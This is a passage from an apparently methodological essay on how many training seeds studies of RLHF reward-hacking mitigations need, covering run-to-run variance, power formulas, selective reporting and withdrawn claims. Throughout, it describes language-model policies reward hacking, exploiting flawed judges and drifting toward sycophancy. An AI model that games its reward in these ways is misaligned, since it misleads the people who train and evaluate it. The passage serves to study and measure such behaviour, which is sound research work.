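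The accuracy figures are a reason for caution about generalizing from model size. The standard deviation of the solve rate was at least twenty times as large in Feng and colleagues' 32B experiment as in these code runs. Feng and colleagues trained each model on only 9,600 sampled answers and tested it on a small set of prompts. The code runs used one-seventh the learning rate, continued for thousands of steps, and took about 11,000 GPU-hours each. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, and no experiment has separated their effects.

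### A penalty that narrows the spread

If unrewarded behaviour drifts because nothing holds it in place, a penalty on drift should make runs more alike. Feng and colleagues tested this by charging the policy for moving away from its starting model, but only on answers that were wrong and correctly formatted. For each token of such an answer, the charge is

$$\beta\,(e^{r} - r - 1), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}}{\pi}$$

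It is zero when the policy and the starting model give the token the same probability, and grows as they diverge. The researchers set β to 0.04 before seeing any results and called the method anchoring.

Across 20 pairs of 1.5B runs, anchoring reduced the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 points and lowered the solve rate by 6.0 points. The anchored policies had learned less of the task, so they had less time to diverge. At step 150, when the unanchored policies had about the same solve rate as the anchored ones did at the end, their standard deviation was 13.9 points. Slower learning explains about half of the reduction in standard deviation. On the shortest-path task, anchoring reduced the standard deviation by 70 percent and the solve rate by 8.3 points.

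In the 7B experiment, anchoring didn't have that drawback. The standard deviation fell from 28.1 to 9.0 points, average disclosure rose from 32 to 80 percent, and the solve rate rose by 6.9 points. This was one model on one task, so the researchers don't claim that the drawback disappears in larger models generally.

The 7B result also shows how many runs it takes to establish that a method reduces variation. The researchers began with 11 pairs, in which the standard deviation fell from 24.2 to 6.2 points, but leaving out any one of four particular pairs made the result statistically inconclusive. They then fixed a plan for eight more pairs before training them. With all 19 pairs, the result remained statistically conclusive whichever one they left out. A mitigation study with three seeds per arm would have had almost no chance of demonstrating this benefit.

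### From checkable rewards to reward models

RLHF differs from these experiments in ways that should reduce variation between runs. It normally includes a KL penalty, which is similar to the penalty Feng and colleagues added. When they applied theirs to every answer, as RLHF does, the standard deviation of disclosure was 6.9 points, so the 18.5 points from the unpenalized runs is probably too high an estimate for typical RLHF. The eight PPO runs also varied less, though they solved fewer problems and may have changed less during training. A reward model scores the whole response, including its tone and its admissions of failure, so RLHF leaves fewer kinds of behaviour entirely unrewarded.

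Other differences suggest the opposite. A program that checks arithmetic is the same in every run, while a retrained reward model can have new flaws. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee stability either, as Huang and colleagues' two overoptimized 1B runs show.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) comes closer to RLHF, because a language model judge supplies the reward. The researchers first planted known tricks in the fine-tuning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, since it would not have found them by itself, and then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems. On the harder problems, a trick took over in 12 of 21 runs, and in most of these it crowded out the others. The runs came from three different starting models and did not all use the same judge, so the differences between them were not due to chance alone. But the result shows that all-or-nothing hacking can occur even when the scorer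 is a language model rather than a program.

Whether RLHF behaves this way probably depends on the flaw in the reward. Reward models often overrate length or lists, and a policy can exploit that to varying degrees, much as the code policies wrote more or fewer slow programs. A mean and a standard deviation then describe the runs well. Runs are more likely to split into two groups when the flaw is a specific trick that earns far more reward than honest work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 successor to the Qwen3-4B benchmark, includes a medical chat task on which the model can earn reward through sycophancy, a fault more typical of RLHF. Repeating that task over many seeds would show which pattern sycophancy follows.

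## How small an improvement a given number of runs can detect

Before repeating any such experiment, a researcher has to decide how many seeds to train. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, lists "How many seeds did you run, and why that many?" among reviewers' most common questions. A short calculation gives the number if the researcher knows roughly how much scores vary between runs.

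### The number of runs for a given gain

Suppose a researcher trains *n* policies with a mitigation and *n* without it, and the final scores in both arms have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The difference between the two averages picks up the variance of both, so its standard error is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

If the mitigation did nothing, the observed difference would fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero in 95 percent of studies. A difference is therefore significant in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level only if it falls outside that range.

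Now suppose the mitigation really adds Δ points. The observed difference varies around Δ, and in 80 percent of studies it comes out above Δ − 0.84 SE. For 80 percent of studies to reach significance, that value has to be at least 1.96 SE, which makes Δ at least 2.80 SE. Solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The first *z* is 1.96 for a 5 percent significance level and 2.58 for a 1 percent level. The second is 0.84 for 80 percent power and 1.28 for 90 percent. With the usual values of 1.96 and 0.84, the formula comes to about 15.7 (σ/Δ)². Detecting a gain of one standard deviation therefore takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a gain half that size takes 63.

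The Δ in the formula should be the smallest improvement the researcher would care about, as the engineering guide recommends, not the gain a pilot showed. The σ is easier to get wrong. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that it should measure only the spread between independent runs of the same recipe. The variation in one run's score between checkpoints and the sampling error of a test set both take less compute to measure, but neither shows how much the score would change with a new seed.

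Verma's runs used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and had a standard deviation of about 5 points. The first row of this table reproduces Verma's results, and the other rows apply the same formula to smaller standard deviations.

| Run-to-run standard deviation | Runs per arm for a 5-point gain | For a 3-point gain | For a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 |
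| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The formula assumes σ is known. A t-test uses an estimate of σ from the same runs, which raises the required number of runs in every cell by one or two per arm.

Detecting a two-point gain can thus take 99 runs or 4, depending on the spread between seeds, which most mitigation papers don't report. The spreads measured so far extend beyond the values behind those two figures, from half a point for the accuracy of large code models to 18.5 points for the rate at which small models admitted failure. With a spread of 18.5 points, detecting even a 10-point change would take 54 runs per arm.

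Detecting Fu and colleagues' 3.8-point lead over the nearest rival would take about 22 runs per arm if the spread were 4.4 points, as it was for the Greek models. Three would be enough if the spread were 1 point.

Three runs can be enough to detect a large improvement. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two versions of a small model that can revise its own text, with three seeds each and no reinforcement learning. The versions differed by 4.2 to 5.0 points on average. Within each version, the original run was at most 0.15 points from the average of the two new runs. No plausible statistical correction would change the conclusion that the versions differ.

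Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted 90 percent power for their Greek-language recipes. At a spread of 4.4 points, the formula gave about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect (6.3 points) and 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect. The control that revealed this spread took one extra training run and overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

The number of runs needed to detect a given improvement is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so reducing the standard deviation can help more than adding runs. Verma found that storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. But Verma also retracted an earlier claim, based on a single seed, that the 4-bit models were as good as the 16-bit ones. A set-up that varies less is useful for testing a mitigation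 only if the results carry over to the models people care about.

### What three runs can detect

Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect for a study whose size is already fixed:

$$\Delta_{\min} = (z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})\;\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between arms is 4.08 points. The minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × 4.08, or 11.4 points.

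Even this is too optimistic, since a researcher with six runs doesn't know σ. Estimating two averages from six scores leaves only four independent pieces of information about the spread (four "degrees of freedom"). The t-distribution allows for this by raising 1.96 to 2.78 and 0.84 to 0.94, and the minimum detectable effect becomes 3.72 × 4.08, or 15.2 points. An exact calculation gives 15.4. The penalty for not knowing σ fades quickly as runs accumulate:

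| Runs per arm | Minimum detectable effect, σ known | Minimum detectable effect, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.4 points | 15.4 points |
| 5 | 8.9 points | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 4.4 points | 4.5 points |

These figures are for a standard deviation of 5 points and scale in proportion to it. If the standard deviation is 1 point, a three-run study can detect a gain of about 3 points.

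A three-run study can still detect a smaller effect, but not often. If the standard deviation is 5 points, its t-test would detect a true five-point gain 16 percent of the time. In a chart of how far to trust a result, Verma rates a five-point gain over three seeds as "suggestive", which seems right. The caption describes the same result as defensible, but Verma's formula doesn't support that.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) usefully applies the minimum detectable effect to a tournament in which language models play games against each other. It calculates the smallest difference in skill that a given number of games could reveal, and what fraction of the differences between models are at least that large. A paper that ranks eight mitigations in a table could do the same to show which differences between them are too small to detect. The tournament's "seeds", however,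 are repeated games between finished models. In an RLHF paper, "seeds" may mean new training runs or only new samples from a model that is already trained, and the two give very different minimum detectable effects.

### When the better method scores lower

With one run per arm there is no estimate of the spread and no test to carry out, so in practice the reader sees two numbers and assumes the higher one belongs to the better method. If the scores are roughly normal, the chance that the truly better method scores lower is

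$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. Take a true gain of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so its average of 2 is only 0.28 standard deviations above zero, and the sign comes out wrong 39 percent of the time. A coin toss would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

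With three runs per arm, the chance of getting the direction of the effect wrong falls to 31 percent, and with ten it falls to 19 percent. Reducing it to 5 percent takes 34 runs per arm. If the standard deviation is 1 point, a single run per arm gives the wrong direction only 8 percent of the time, which would be acceptable for many practical decisions.

Requiring statistical significance removes most results with the wrong sign, but it also removes nearly all of the correct ones. With three runs per arm, a true gain of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5, a t-test reaches significance in about 7 percent of studies. About one in seven of those significant results has the wrong sign, making a helpful mitigation appear harmful.

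### All-or-nothing outcomes

When each run either shows reward hacking or doesn't, counting the runs that do is more natural than averaging scores, and exact tests exist for small counts.

Suppose all three baseline runs hack and none of the three mitigated runs does. If the mitigation made no difference, the three hacked runs could be any three of the six, and there are 20 ways to choose them. Two of those ways put all three in the same arm, so the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 2/20, or 0.10.

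A study with three runs per arm and a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach p < 0.05 on a two-sided Fisher's exact test, however well the mitigation works. Even if every run with the mitigation succeeds and every run without it fails, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per arm, the same result gives 2/70, or 0.03. A one-sided test chosen in advance would give exactly 0.05 with three runs per arm.

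A similar limit applies to ordinary scores if the researcher doesn't assume a normal distribution. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, compares runs that share a seed. Its permutation test tries every combination of plus and minus signs on the differences within pairs and counts how many give a total at least as extreme as the real one. Three pairs have only eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. Reaching significance takes at least six pairs that all favour the same method. For yes-or-no outcomes, the study uses McNemar's exact test, which ignores pairs where both runs had the same outcome and needs at least six pairs where they differed.

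A t-test can reach significance with three runs per arm because it assumes the scores are normally distributed. That assumption fails when some runs collapse and others don't, and three runs are far too few to check it.

Three clean runs are also weak evidence about how often a mitigated policy will hack. If the true rate were 70 percent, all three runs would still come out clean 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). The two-sided 95 percent interval for the hacking rate therefore runs from 0 to 71 percent. Ten clean runs lower the upper end to 31 percent, and thirty lower it to 12 percent. No mitigation study in the earlier table trained enough runs per arm to rule out a 10 percent hacking rate.

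Even ten seeds per setting can give a borderline result. In the hacktrace experiments, seven of ten runs hacked without the mitigation and two of ten with it, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.07. Comparing honest runs instead, one of ten without the mitigation and seven of ten with it, gives 0.02. The two p-values differ because some runs collapsed and were neither hacking nor honest. A careful researcher would choose which outcome to count before seeing the results. If the true hacking rates were 70 and 20 percent, a study would need roughly 18 runs per setting for 80 percent power.

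### Counting prompts as if they were runs

The p-value of about 1.5 in a trillion for foresighted policy optimization came from treating each of the 696 test prompts with a clear winner as a coin toss. But Gauthier and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 for every training run, so all the prompts compare the same pair of policies and provide only one observation, rather than 696, of how the two training methods differ.

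Suppose two methods are equally good, but retraining both changes the true win rate of one resulting policy over the other, which varies around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 696 prompts, a measured win rate has a standard error of 1.9 points, and in a two-sided binomial test any result more than 3.7 points from 50 percent is significant. Across retrainings, however, the measured win rate has a standard deviation of √(5² + 1.9²), or 5.3 points, so the test would give a significant difference between the two equal methods in 49 percent of studies instead of 5 percent.

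Adding prompts makes this worse. With 10,000 prompts, the test would find a significant difference 85 percent of the time. That result would usually be correct, because the two policies do differ, but the difference would still be due to the seed.

The model also shows how much variation between retrained pairs each published result could withstand. Pairs would have to vary by about 6.5 points before the first version's 63.2 percent win rate would be unremarkable for two equal methods. For the second version's 54.6 percent, a spread of only 1.5 points would push the one-sided p-value above 0.05. Nobody has measured the real spread. It could be small, because each policy trained on just 500 prompts and may not have moved far from its starting point. I still think the first result would probably survive a few more seeds, but I have little confidence that the second would.

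Verma takes roughly the same position. One seed is enough for a quantity that can be measured precisely by running many prompts through a single finished model, such as the speedup from a software change, but not for a two-point gain from training or a claim that a method is stable. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies the same rule to checkpoints, averaging those from one seed before making comparisons because checkpoints from the same run don't count as separate runs.

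*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) shows what a study can do when it can run only a few seeds. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with checkable rewards and tried several ways of giving it extra knowledge. Each variant had one seed, and the control had two. On 87 hard problems, the variant with hints in its prompts led the first control run by 0.9 points and the second by 1.9. The variant that learned from a teacher's solutions trailed them by 5.2 and 4.1 points, respectively.

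Yang computes error bars by resampling the problems and states that they leave out run-to-run variation. Adding the variance between the two controls gives a minimum detectable effect of about 3 points, and Yang bases no claim on a smaller difference. That threshold may be slightly too low, because the published intervals and a one-point gap between the controls imply closer to 4 points at 80 percent power. The study would detect a 3-point effect only about half the time. Using the higher threshold hardly changes the interpretation of the results, which is that the teacher's solutions probably hurt and the effect of the hints is unknown.

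### Noise from small test sets

More prompts don't replace more runs, but when a study has too few prompts, each one also has a large effect on the score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine released models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed used to sample the answers. Two of the tests were AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and AMC'23, which has 40, so a single question is worth 3.3 percentage points on the first and 2.5 on the second.

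The reported standard deviation between repeated tests of the same model was 5 to 15 points. In the final comparison, with sampling settings tuned for each model, the 1.5-billion-parameter models built on DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points on AIME'24 and below 2 points on MATH500, which has 500 questions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations per model on tests this small. They rechecked several published gains from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Three models called Open-RS had reported improvements of 10 to 15 percent. Over ten evaluations on AIME'24, these models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent, while the model they started from averaged 28.7. Another model, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0 percent and improved on the other tests too.

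Ten evaluations per model is a minimum and may be too few to detect a small improvement. With a standard deviation of 5 points and ten evaluations of each model, the minimum detectable effect on AIME'24 is about 6 points. The recheck is therefore good evidence against a ten-point gain from Open-RS but provides little evidence for or against a three-point one. It covers only the released models, not a second training run of the Open-RS recipe.

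Both kinds of noise belong in the power formula. If a researcher averages *k* evaluations of each trained model, the variance to use is

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{k}$$

Suppose a recipe has a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, and a single evaluation adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a five-point gain then takes 19 training runs per arm with one evaluation each, but only 5 with ten evaluations each. Sampling more answers usually takes far less computing time than training another model. The reduction in runs is smaller when training contributes more of the noise. At a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points, ten evaluations per run lower the requirement from 32 runs per arm to 18, and further evaluations cannot lower it below 16.

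Verma had the same problem with a search agent. One checkpoint scored 66.7 percent on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6 percent on 500. With 36 questions, the 95 percent margin is about 16 points either way, wider than most gaps between neighbouring checkpoints. Two later tests of another checkpoint, both with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall scores of 30.8 and 23.1 percent. Sampling error can't easily explain a gap that large, and Verma leaves it unresolved. Test conditions are one possible cause, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one unchanged model's score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

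RLHF studies tend to use hundreds of test prompts, as Gauthier and colleagues did, so evaluation noise is usually a smaller problem than it is with a 30-question mathematics test. Variation between runs is more likely to limit how small an improvement these studies can detect.

### Estimating the spread from a few runs

These calculations need a value for σ, and researchers often estimate it from three runs. If scores are normally distributed, a three-run estimate falls below the true standard deviation 63 percent of the time. The estimate is less than half the true value 22 percent of the time, so a study planned with it will have less than a quarter of the runs it needs.

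Kirouane and Petrocheilos's figure of 11 runs per arm uses a standard deviation estimated from three seeds. That estimate is so uncertain that the number of runs needed could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 400. The data alone can't rule out the upper end, though it is hard to believe for a test where scores differ by a few points. Yang's two control runs provide even less information, because two runs can easily have similar scores by chance.

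The engineering guide suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. That narrows the range considerably, but the number of runs needed could still be 0.5 to 3.3 times the number calculated from the pilot. With the 20 runs that Colas and colleagues recommend, the range is 0.6 to 2.1 times. For most RLHF teams, a 20-run pilot would take more computing time than the study itself.

Estimating the spread between seeds from the study's own runs takes less compute. A researcher who trains six methods with three seeds each can pool the spread within each method, which gives an estimate about as good as 13 runs of one method would. Pooling works only if the methods vary by similar amounts across seeds, and the protected and unprotected runs in the Qwen3-4B experiments did not.

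## How selection inflates reported gains

The calculations so far assume that researchers report every run they planned. Chance then raises some published gains and lowers others, and the errors roughly cancel out over many studies. When readers see mainly the results that turned out well, the published results overstate the average gain. This selection can happen at any stage, from choosing a seed to deciding whether to submit a paper, and it doesn't require dishonesty. For example, a researcher may look for bugs after a disappointing run but not after a good one.

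### The best of several seeds

Suppose a researcher trains one recipe several times and reports only the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest will exceed the recipe's true mean by these amounts on average:

| Runs | Excess in standard deviations | Excess if the standard deviation is 1 point | Excess if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |
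| 3 | 0.85 | 0.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 points | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.9 points | 9.3 points |

At the 5-point standard deviation that Verma measured, picking the best of five runs adds more than the 3.8 points by which Fu and colleagues' method led its nearest rival. Someone who trains the recipe once with a new seed will score lower than that best run five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best. The lower score would look like a failed replication even if the code and data were perfect.

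Averaging the best few runs removes only part of the bias, because the best three of five runs still average 0.55 standard deviations above the true mean. Two of the seven papers on Henderson and colleagues' list averaged their best runs in this way.

Reporting the best run for both methods is fair only if their scores vary equally. If two methods both average 50 points, but one has a standard deviation of 5 and the other 2, their best runs out of five will average 55.8 and 52.3. Some mitigations are useful because they make runs more alike, as Feng and colleagues' anchoring did, but in this example the more consistent method would appear 3.5 points worse. Reporting only the best run also hides collapses. If a recipe collapses on half of its seeds, the best of three runs will still be a healthy one 87.5 percent of the time.

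### Checkpoints, settings, tasks and judges

Neighbouring checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so choosing among ten checkpoints inflates a score less than choosing among ten runs. It still inflates the score, because the policy samples new answers at each evaluation, which adds noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and the policy's true quality stays the same over ten checkpoints, the highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 3 points better than it is.

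Choosing checkpoints by gold score in RLHF also hides the later decline that a mitigation should prevent, because a table of peak scores leaves it out. At its best checkpoint, plain PPO matched Fu and colleagues' method, but later collapsed. Comparing one method's peak with another's final score is even worse, as the Atari results for CURL and DER showed.

Tuning creates further opportunities for selection. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method, with one run each, and all 20 are equally good. On average, the best run will score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the researcher will naturally report its setting as the right one. If the baseline had only one run, at its default setting, the whole excess will look like a gain. Coste and colleagues chose KL penalties by the score they reported, but they at least did so for every method. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward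 Hacking* recommends giving every arm the same number of preference pairs, training steps, generated tokens and judge queries. A fair comparison also requires trying the same number of settings for each arm.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a case of unequal tuning from outside RLHF in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. A team reported that its new optimizer beat a widely used one, but another researcher then found that the team had tuned the older optimizer badly. Running more seeds would have measured the misleading gap more precisely without correcting it.

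Researchers can also choose tasks and judges after seeing the results. Suppose they test an ineffective mitigation on five tasks, using two judges for each. If the ten results were independent, at least one would show a significant gain 22 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for a single planned comparison. The real figure would be lower, because both judges score the same policies. Still, Eisenstein and colleagues found, and openly reported, that the choice of judge can change the conclusion.

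Competitions select the best of many entries by design. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) cites an analysis of Kaggle competitions which found that, in several of them, the winner's improvement was smaller than the evaluation noise.

Selecting across both settings and seeds inflates the result further. A researcher who tries four equally good settings with three seeds each and reports the best run has picked the best of 12, which adds 1.63 standard deviations to the reported result on average.

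### Studies that never appear

Published gains can be too large even if every published study reports all its runs, because studies that found no significant gain may never appear. Suppose a mitigation truly adds 2 points and the standard error of the comparison is 4 points, roughly what three runs per arm give when the standard deviation is 5 points. An observed gain is then significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 4, or about 8 points. Any study that finds a significant gain will therefore report at least about four times the true gain.

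The average gain among those significant studies is

$$\Delta + SE\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad c = 1.96 - \frac{\Delta}{SE}$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. With a standard error of 4 points, this gives:

| True gain | Chance of a significant gain | Average gain in the significant studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 9.4 points |
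| 2 points | 7% | 9.6 points |
| 4 points | 17% | 10.0 points |
| 8 points | 52% | 11.1 points |
| 16 points | 98% | 16.2 points |

The significant studies report a gain of about 10 points whether the mitigation really adds 0, 2 or 4, so readers can infer very little about the real gain from the published one. The exaggeration shrinks as power rises, and at 80 percent power it is only about an eighth of the true gain. But as Verma remarks, almost nobody trains the 99 runs per arm that this power can require for a 2-point gain.

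Most of the mitigation studies in the earlier table don't test for significance across training runs, so selection plausibly depends only on whether the new method scored higher. This filter is weaker than one based on significance, but it still inflates reported gains. Suppose each arm has one run and the true gain is 2 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the studies that favour the new method report an average gain of 6.4 points. If it is 1 point, they report an average of 2.2. The inflation therefore depends heavily on the spread between runs, which few papers measure.

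Selection also raises the share of published methods that don't work. Suppose researchers test 100 mitigations, of which 10 add 5 points and 90 do nothing, again with a standard error of 4 points. On average, 2.4 of the useful ones and 2.3 of the useless ones will show a significant gain. If only those studies appear, about half of the published mitigations will be useless, although each test had the usual 5 percent error rate. The proportions are invented, but the problem arises whenever most ideas fail and studies have low power.

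### Why researchers and reviewers favour gains

Karl and colleagues blame the shortage of null results largely on how reviewers judge papers. Under conference guidelines, reviewers assess novelty, significance and relevance. These are hard to judge, so reviewers treat a better score, which is easy to see, as a stand-in for the paper's worth. Proposing a new method also offers a much better chance of publication than reimplementing several existing methods and comparing them carefully. Researchers therefore tend to avoid projects likely to produce a null result.

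High computing costs add to the pressure. A team that has spent thousands of GPU-hours on a promising result has little reason to run more seeds that may weaken it, and it would get little credit for writing up a null result that took as much computing. Karl and colleagues add that rewarding the highest score favours groups with the most computing power, since they can make more attempts.

The researchers who invent a method usually also run the comparison with its rivals. They know its settings better than the baseline's and benefit if it wins. Reviewers have few ways to check how many attempts came before the published one. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a language model agent to audit 100 randomly chosen papers from the conference. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of them, but it found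 the code that produced every traced result in only 8 percent. Released code may also omit runs that the researchers discarded.

Mistakes can survive because conferences rarely correct published papers. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the researcher who found the badly tuned optimizer never wrote a paper about it, believing the research community would not value one. In their RLHF example, Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues and others used a formula for the KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling that later work showed to be only a loose upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had rechecked the original results. The error shouldn't change which method scored higher at the same *n*, because the formula gives both methods the same KL value, but it could change the shape of the curves.

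Reviewers still need some filter. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no more reliable way to vet so many papers quickly than peer review. A higher score at least suggests that a method can work. A null result is harder to interpret, because the idea may be bad or the researcher may have made a mistake. There are also countless ideas that don't work, and a null result from one run per arm provides little evidence about any of them.

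These are good reasons to reject uninformative studies, but not to judge a study by its outcome. A precise null result for a popular mitigation could save other teams months of work. Karl and colleagues also don't want null results to make up most of the literature, but they would publish those likely to have enough impact. Selecting papers by their question and design would still keep out weak ones, without favouring those that got positive results by chance.

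Conferences have begun to make some room for replications and negative results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces a new official track for replications, whether they confirm, partly confirm or fail to confirm published claims. The track accepted 16 papers for presentation on 10 December, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026). Voss's *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (2026) reports that NeurIPS also now formally accepts negative results as a type of contribution.

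### What the 2026 ICML reproductions tested

The largest recent check of machine learning papers was an open competition run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing research. It ran from 15 July to 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants used coding agents to check papers accepted by ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and published a logbook of each attempt. An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim.

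*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. The judge verified at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and every claim in 12 percent (266 papers). It found at least one false or contested claim in 23 percent. Many other cases were inconclusive because material was missing or the test was too small.

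These figures don't measure selective reporting. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructed agents to test each paper's major claims, at reduced scale if a fuller test was impractical, but didn't ask them to run multiple seeds or count the runs that the original researchers left out. An agent that reran published code with its original seed could reproduce a lucky result almost exactly and count it as verified. The confirmed errors Abid describes include a flawed theorem and a mismatch between the mathematics and the code, neither of which depends on the seed.

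The competition removed the common incentive to favor positive results over negative ones, because the Hugging Face (2026) scoring rules gave two points for either fully reproducing or fully refuting a claim. But an inconclusive result earned nothing, which may have encouraged participants to claim more certainty than they had.

The verdicts also depended on which test the agent chose. A commenter replying to ProCreations, who placed second, counted the public records again and found 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. In one case, an agent tested a mathematical statement at the exact end of its stated range and refuted it. Another agent tested mostly points inside the range, attributed a miss near the end to slow convergence, and got a "verified" verdict.

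A separate audit of the 168 papers that ICML chose for talks suggests why reviewers don't routinely repeat experiments. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* that the median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, and that 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each. The auditing company, SAI, completed 105 reproductions but reproduced more than 80 percent of the claims in only eight of those papers. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts the same eight among the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The reasons it lists for failure include missing files, broken software packages and discontinued models, so a paper can fail this audit without having reported its runs selectively.

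### Claims withdrawn after more runs

Researchers who repeated their own experiments provide better evidence of how chance results get reported as findings. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites. They corrected specific faults by fine-tuning it on a second model's judgments, using a mix of reinforcement learning and imitation for some faults and supervised fine-tuning for others.

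In an earlier draft, one research team reported that this kind of training could not teach an agent to click a filter on a job site, because the agent had failed all 14 times. They then trained the agent with five seeds and tested it on new screens, where it clicked the filter 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent of the time. The earlier failure had been one unlucky draw from a very wide range. The withdrawn claim was a negative one, so selection can favour any striking result, including a supposed limit on what training can do.

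Sahu and Pandey also withdrew a learning curve. With one seed, the agent's success at typing a required note rose from 47 to 82 percent as training examples increased from 4 to 16. Over three draws of the training data, the averages were 44, 25 and 40 percent. A third result fell from 40 to 14 percent when they replaced one seed tested on its own training screens with five seeds tested on new ones. None of the five exceeded 18 percent, so testing on training data probably inflated the original figure more than a lucky seed did.

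Changing only the seed would have missed much of this variation. For the job-site filter, the choice of training data accounted for 48 percent of the variance and the seed for at most 10 percent. How the researchers varied the data also mattered. None of 24 runs failed badly when they drew subsets from one batch of examples, but 3 of 10 did when they collected fresh batches.

They then estimated how often a single-run comparison would show the wrong sign for a published gain of 7.7 points for a similar agent. With a standard deviation of about 30 points, as in their least stable experiments, they got 33 to 44 percent. But nobody has measured the standard deviation for the published method. If it were 5 points, the figure would be about 14 percent.

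Sahu and Pandey disclose another form of selection in their own report. After an early success on one website, they added trials there, partly to reach significance. The final result was 8 successes in 20 trials against 0 in 15 (p = 0.006). Testing at the 5 percent level and then again after doubling the data raises the false-positive rate to about 8 percent, and five evenly spaced tests raise it to about 14 percent. This result would probably remain significant after a correction. But they stopped at five trials per arm on two websites where they saw no difference. An agent with a true success rate of 40 percent would fail all five trials about 8 percent of the time, so those null results are much less certain.

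Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions after retraining their 35-billion-parameter Greek model with new seeds. Before the retraining, they had blamed the training data for the model's disappointing accuracy and spent several weeks building five more datasets. They had also scored their training examples for signs of real reasoning, such as backtracking, and kept the highest-scoring quarter. They expected this quarter to beat a random quarter by more than 2 points, but accuracy was 69.5 percent with the selected examples and 69.0 percent with the random ones.

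The best of the study's 15 training variants scored 76.5 percent, slightly below the original model's 77.2. If all 15 had been equally good, with the measured standard deviation of 4.4 points, the best would be expected to score 7.6 points above the average by luck alone. A paper that compared only the best variant with an average one could have reported a large gain from a better recipe. One difference did hold up, a 6.9-point effect of training order, which was estimated across all 15 variants rather than from a single pair.

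Some of their other mistakes came from unfair comparisons, which adding seeds could not have fixed. On the same questions, the model scored 1.4 points higher when reasoning in Greek than in English, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. It had seemed 17.5 points worse in Greek when the English questions were easier. On commonsense questions, the model lost 6.6 points relative to the right starting model. An earlier draft had compared it with the wrong one and reported a gain of 12.6 points.

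### The missing measurement for RLHF mitigations

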